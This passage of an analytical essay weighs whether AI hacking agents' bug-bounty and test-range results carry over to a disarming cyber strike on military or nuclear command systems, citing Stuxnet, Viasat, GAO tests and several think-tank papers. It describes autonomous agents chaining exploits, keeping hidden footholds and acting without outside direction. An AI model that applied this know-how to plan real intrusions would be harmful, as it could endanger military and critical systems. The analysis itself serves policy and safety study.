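| Duration | Damage over months, after which Iran replaced the machines | Immediate loss of service, with weeks of replacing modems |

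Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian official, first described the Viasat attack as a huge loss of communications, but later said that the armed forces had relied mainly on other links. The military effect was therefore smaller than one would expect from the number of modems disabled.

Viasat's weak point resembled the targets in bounty programmes. It belonged to a commercial supplier and was a standard type of product on the edge of a network, like the GlobalProtect and NetScaler systems in which testers have found flaws. An agent that is good at finding mistakes in such products and then moving laterally could plausibly help with much of a similar attack.

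Stuxnet offers less support for extrapolating from web results. Somebody had to carry the program into Natanz, where it had to work without its makers watching and correcting it. GAO also warns that air-gapped weapons can be attacked through USB devices and discs. An agent could help write a program for such an attack beforehand, but it would not get the live feedback that mattered so much in XBOW's tests.

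### How military targets differ from bounty websites

The entries for internal networks and weapons below generalise from a small number of public cases, and individual systems may differ a good deal.

| | Bounty website | Public military website | Internal military network | Weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Open to anyone on the internet | The same | Needs a login, a flaw in a gateway or a foothold inside | Often needs a route through other networks, or physical access |
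| Software | Mostly common web software | Much the same, including commercial products | Commercial products in a private arrangement | Purpose-built, with commercial and open-source parts |
| Copies for practice | Often free or for sale | Available for the commercial parts | Parts are available, but the layout is secret | Hard to obtain as a whole, though some components are for sale |
| Monitoring | Varies, and the owner expects testers | Varies, and one route inwards set off no warning | Varies, and little is public | Often poor in the 2012–2017 tests |
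| Recovery | The owner repairs the site, often within weeks or months | Similar, and the department fixed all 138 flaws from 2016 | May require new passwords and checks on many machines | May require outside specialists, as in one GAO case |

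## Whether web results extrapolate to a disarming strike

On 25 March 2025, Jim Mitre, who directs work on global and emerging risks at RAND, warned a US Senate subcommittee that AI might make a disarming cyber strike possible. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide variety of mental tasks, might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon". His example was a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's defences that it would allow "a splendid first cyber strike that completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike".

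In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), Mitre asked senators to imagine a company whose next model could do the work of a million top programmers. He was describing what AGI might do, and he cited no bounty results. XBOW had ranked only eleventh in the US a month earlier. Mitre also said that adopting a new technology has historically mattered more than being first to a breakthrough, which is a reason to doubt that one wonder weapon would decide much by itself.

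The strike Mitre described is narrower than its name suggests. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that a "splendid first strike" in nuclear strategy destroys a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. Mitre's version would only stop the victim from replying with a cyberattack. A country that lost all its hacking tools could still fire its missiles, so preventing every kind of retaliation would take much more.

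### Who cites bounty results

Bounty results seem to play only a small part in the published arguments about first strikes. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, does cite XBOW. The company had reported that GPT-5 greatly improved its agent, and Withers uses this as one of several signs that AI models' hacking skills are advancing quickly.

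Later in the paper, Withers argues that fully automated attacks could make military first strikes more viable, because attackers would need less time between choosing a target and hitting it. Withers does not offer XBOW's results as evidence for this, and warns that AI was doing better in controlled tests than in real operations. But a hurried reader could take the results as support for the argument because both appear in the same paper.

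*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes a bolder case that AI is turning cyberattacks into strategic weapons. Its evidence comes mainly from AI systems that found flaws in open-source code and from attacks attributed to states. It mentions BountyBench, a test based on bug-bounty tasks, only to argue that benchmarks understate agents' abilities. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article by researchers who study autonomous hacking, relies on Irregular's tests and on the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025.

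### What would have to be true

Six things would have to be true for XBOW's success to lead to a disarming strike.

| Condition | Support from bounty results | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents find real flaws in websites | Strong | Controlled tests on web applications |
| The skill carries over to other software | Some, from cases such as Bing's image search | Tests on native code and simulated networks |
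| Military software has similar flaws | Strong for public websites, though the hunters were human | Official tests of weapons |
| Agents can reach that software | Very little, because the listed systems were open to hunters | One human hunter's route inwards from an Army recruiting site |
| Access produces the intended military effect | None, because hunters stop once they have proved a flaw | Past attacks, such as those on Natanz and Viasat |
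| The effects come together and last long enough | None | Very little that is public |

The strike needs all six, so strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. An agent that could break any program would still be useless against a missile launcher it could not reach. Most of the measured progress has been in finding and exploiting flaws, which researchers can test cheaply and safely, and there is no public benchmark for disabling an enemy's forces.

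A disarming strike would also deprive attackers of some of their usual advantages. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concluded that there is no single answer to which side AI will help. Two of the arguments for attackers are that they choose whom to strike and that they need only one success. Both fit a bounty hunter well, but in a disarming strike the victim's forces determine the targets, and one surviving weapon may be enough for the victim to retaliate.

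Withers worries that the best AI will become so expensive to run that defenders cannot afford to protect everything, while attackers can concentrate on one weak part. An attacker who had to disable everything would face costs closer to the defender's.

### Five hundred flaws and twenty systems

A hypothetical example shows how much a fixed list of targets matters. If an agent tests 10,000 websites that its operators chose because they looked promising, and succeeds on 5% of them, it finds 500 flaws, counting one per site.

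Suppose a military planner names 20 systems that must all fail at once. If the agent had an independent 5% chance of breaking into each, it would break into one on average. It would have a 64% chance of breaking into at least one, but only about a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of breaking into all 20.

Even these figures assume that the 5% success rate applies to the planner's list. In the earlier example, choosing the most promising 10,000 of 200,000 sites raised the success rate from 0.5% to 5%. If the operators' selection had the same effect here, the agent would have just under a 10% chance of breaking into at least one of 20 sites picked at random from the whole group.

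The agent's success rate against the planner's 20 systems could be lower than 0.5%, because many of them are hard to reach. It could also be higher than 5%, since GAO's study found weapons that still had their default passwords. The 500 web flaws provide little evidence about which is more likely, because none of them came from a system like these.

Shared software also changes the odds. If all 20 systems run the same program, and the agent needs only a flaw in that program, it breaks into all of them or none. The table compares this case with two other arrangements, at the 5% success rate and at 90% for a much better agent.

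| Software on the 20 systems | At least one falls (5% agent) | All 20 fall (5% agent) | All 20 fall (90% agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different program on each | 64% | 1 in 10²⁶ | 12% |
| Four programs, each on five systems | 19% | 1 in 160,000 | 66% |
| One program on all 20 | 5% | 5% | 90% |

When targets share software, the 5% agent is less likely to break into at least one of them but far more likely to break into all of them. Someone planning a disarming strike would therefore care more about whether an agent had found a flaw in a program that all the targets used than about how many flaws it had found.

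The bottom row is too favourable to the attacker. A shared flaw helps only if the attacker can reach every copy of the program and every owner has left it vulnerable. The GlobalProtect flaw, for example, was more serious where the owner had turned on an optional feature. Armed forces that know about the danger can also use different software for systems that back each other up.

### Why the results might carry over

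Web results may matter partly because they bear on a long-standing shortage of cyber experts. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have rarely had strategic effects because attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work within complex secrecy rules and to assemble enough experts. Sulmeyer considers the shortage of experts the most important limit and expects AI agents to relieve it.

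The most sophisticated operations take months of preparation and thousands of hours of work, according to Withers. Research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by Just Security, found that Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, after the attackers exhausted their initial technical resources. An agent that does expert work on thousands of systems at once could keep replenishing those resources during a campaign. XBOW's record is relevant evidence because finding and exploiting flaws is part of that expert work.

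The Just Security article describes a future agent that could run a whole campaign by itself, doing work that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. According to the article, such agents could be technically feasible before 2030, though extrapolating from current trends has obvious limitations.

Finding flaws also seems to be a fairly general skill. General-purpose models that do well on websites have broken into simulated company networks and exploited browser code. Bahrami and colleagues report that in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37% a year earlier.

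Progress has been faster than these writers assumed. Bahrami and colleagues relied on METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. By November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months for its largely software-based tasks. Arguments based on what agents could not do in 2025 may therefore soon be out of date.

The weak internal defences that GAO found in weapons also support extrapolation, at least for an agent that has already got inside.

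### XBOW's argument of March 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". In March 2026, XBOW responded with *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026), which accepted this as a fair description of general-purpose AI but argued that it underrated systems built for hacking. When one of XBOW's short-lived agents reaches a dead end, another can start afresh on a different route.

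Ziegler gave two examples. In the first, one of XBOW's practice challenges, the agent noticed that a website's error messages revealed information about an encrypted cookie, a small file that identifies a user. It wrote a program that used those messages to decrypt the cookie one byte at a time, and finished in 17.5 minutes. The second, which Ziegler calls a 48-step exploit chain, appears to be the file-reading flaw in TiTiler.

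The TiTiler example is less impressive than it sounds, because the 48 steps were the agent's whole search on one server, whereas AISI's 32-step attack requires an agent to move between machines. The 1,060 in Ziegler's title is the number of reports XBOW submitted, and organisations had accepted fewer than half of them by June 2025.

Ziegler acknowledged that the main limitation is that XBOW works within the agreed scope of a penetration test. The *International AI Safety Report* was discussing complete attacks, which include lateral movement, keeping access and stealing data. Ziegler argued that the gap was closing faster than the report suggested.

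Events soon supported Ziegler on the timing. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack the following month, and GPT-6.2 Astra later solved the much harder Zero Energy range in every run. But both are general-purpose models, which Ziegler had said gave too modest a picture of what AI could do.

### From flaws to strategic weapons

Bahrami and colleagues try to close the remaining gap between web results and a disarming strike. The security scholar Maschmeyer argues that hackers face a "subversive trilemma", in which improving an attack's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. Bahrami and colleagues reply that the trilemma results from the limits of human teams. They argue that an AI system could watch a target continuously, keep several ways in and write a new exploit whenever the victim repaired a flaw.

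They also compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If an attacker disables 50 systems a day and the victim restores 40, the number out of action grows by ten a day and reaches 300 after a month. An attack that outpaces recovery can be as harmful as physical destruction, even though each system is repairable. They apply this to an electricity grid, where new faults could appear faster than engineers could diagnose the old ones.

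This is a good argument that AI could make a long cyber campaign much more damaging, but it does not show that such a campaign could disarm anyone. A victim that loses ten more systems each day has weeks to retaliate, and a strong reason to do so while it still can.

The paper's assessment of real campaigns is more cautious than its title. It credits Israel's operations against Iran with speed and intensity but calls the evidence of control only "emerging", because it finds no confirmed change in Iran's behaviour. It reports no public evidence of control in the Russian and Chinese campaigns, and no publicly known complete example of an AI-enabled strategic campaign. One of the lead authors works for Dreadnode, which builds hacking agents, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

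Withers also points out that intruders usually direct their programs from outside, and that defenders can detect or cut off that communication. A program containing a capable AI model could decide for itself what to do next, which matters for closed networks. Stuxnet took years to prepare because it had to work almost without outside direction, and a more adaptable program might need less preparation. Somebody would still have to get the program inside, and enough computing power to run the model would have to be brought in with it or found there.

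### Why they might not

A web agent usually learns quickly whether an attack has worked. An attacker who has planted a program in an enemy's command network may not find out whether it works until the enemy tries to give an order, when there may be no time for a second attempt.

Sulmeyer's point about unpredictable effects applies here, separately from the shortage of experts. More agents can find more flaws, but they can't remove doubt about how a secret system will respond to interference. As Bahrami and colleagues note, the Defense Science Board wrote in 2017 that nobody can store a cyber weapon and be confident it will work when needed. An update or a changed setting may close the way in without the attacker noticing.

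Bahrami and colleagues answer that an AI system could constantly check its access and replace whatever it lost. That would help, but activity inside a network also gives the victim chances to discover the attacker. Suppose an attacker keeps footholds in 20 systems, and each foothold has a 1% chance of being discovered per month. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 stay hidden for a year is about 9%. One discovery could also lead the victim to search all the other systems.

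Repeated attempts also make it harder to extrapolate from XBOW's results on HackerOne. Failed attempts there had little consequence for XBOW, but in a crisis between nuclear powers, a failed attack could reveal what the attacker was planning.

Most web flaws are also several steps away from any military effect. Even the flaws in Bing, among the most serious that XBOW has found, gave the agent control of servers that process images. To disable a weapon, an attacker must also know which computer controls it, which commands would stop it and whether its crew could still operate it by hand. An agent could help work this out from stolen documents, but bounty programmes do not test that ability.

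### Nuclear command networks

The most demanding version of the claim is that AI could stop a country from using its nuclear weapons. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), their March interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to prevent retaliation: destroying all the weapons, disabling the networks that command them, or building missile defences strong enough to stop whatever the victim launches.

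Hacking matters most for the command networks, and Winter-Levy considered it the most plausible way for AI to threaten them. Lalwani said the American network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, command centres and communication links. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground.

Winter-Levy gave three reasons to expect a cyberattack on such networks to be difficult:

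- Nuclear powers probably protect these networks better than almost any others. They use several networks with different software, and will use AI for defence too.
- An attacker would probably need to keep access for a long time. If the victim discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.
- The attacker could not safely test the attack on the real network, because a test might look like the start of a first strike.

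The attacker would therefore have to practise on a model of the network, which could only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system. This could be a serious handicap, since XBOW's agents did markedly worse without a live application to probe, even when they had its source code. Someone attacking a nuclear command network might have neither the code nor a live system.

Silencing the commanders might not be enough either. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the crew to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, designed to trigger retaliation automatically if the country's leadership appeared to be gone.

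Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which collects arguments on both sides, lists nuclear weapons among the reasons to doubt that even artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give one country total dominance. One argument it gives is that states can keep nuclear command systems thoroughly air-gapped.

Winter-Levy's argument relies partly on the assumption that nuclear powers protect their command networks well, which outsiders cannot check. These states have every reason to do so, but the officials who assured GAO that their weapons were secure also had good reason to protect them. Winter-Levy accepted that the networks almost certainly have flaws and stressed how uncertain any assessment must be. Redundancy and the difficulty of testing are stronger arguments against a disarming strike, because both would still hinder an attacker who knew of many flaws.

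### Those who think an AI gap endangers deterrence

Some writers accept much of this but still expect a large AI lead to weaken nuclear deterrence. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks the danger will come mainly from cheaper weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker has the cost advantage. If AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have it instead. Pimpale expects AI to cut military costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That could also make it affordable to build enough satellites and underwater drones to track a rival's submarines.

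Hacking has only a supporting role in this account. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could hack early-warning systems outright, but suggests that AI-discovered flaws could confuse or delay them. Pimpale's example of such flaw-finding is Mythos Preview, not XBOW. Winter-Levy likewise said a cyberattack might give the rest of a first strike more time.

A brief delay could be valuable. Land-based missiles take roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, while Pimpale writes that a submarine's missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. An attack that confused the victim's radars would only have to last those ten minutes. But it would have to work at exactly the right moment, and the attacker would still have to destroy the victim's weapons by other means. Bounty results do not show that agents can deliver an effect on schedule.

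The two sides disagree most about countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that many, such as decoys or netting over the roads that missile launchers use, are cheap and need no advanced AI. Pimpale replies that a country without the AI lead could pay more for each new missile silo than its rival pays to defeat it. Web results cannot help settle this dispute because it is about the cost of hardware.

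Another disagreement is over how fast AI will advance. Winter-Levy and Lalwani generally assume that countries have time to respond to each other's advances, though Lalwani acknowledged that a very rapid jump in AI could change the calculation. In a scenario from an Institute for Law & AI commentary, a country with AGI sets "100 million Alan Turings" to work on its rivals' cyber defences. If anything like that happened, the 2025 results of web agents would be poor evidence either way about whether a disarming strike would work, because the attackers would be far more capable than XBOW.

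The inference from web results to a disarming strike could also cause harm if governments believe it. Mitre warned the Senate that countries' perceptions of AGI could become as critical as the technology itself. Pimpale expects governments that fear for their deterrents to build more weapons, shorten the time allowed for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack. The Just Security article warns that a rival could mistake an autonomous agent's intrusion for an attack on its nuclear command, and it calls on states to promise not to use such agents against those networks.
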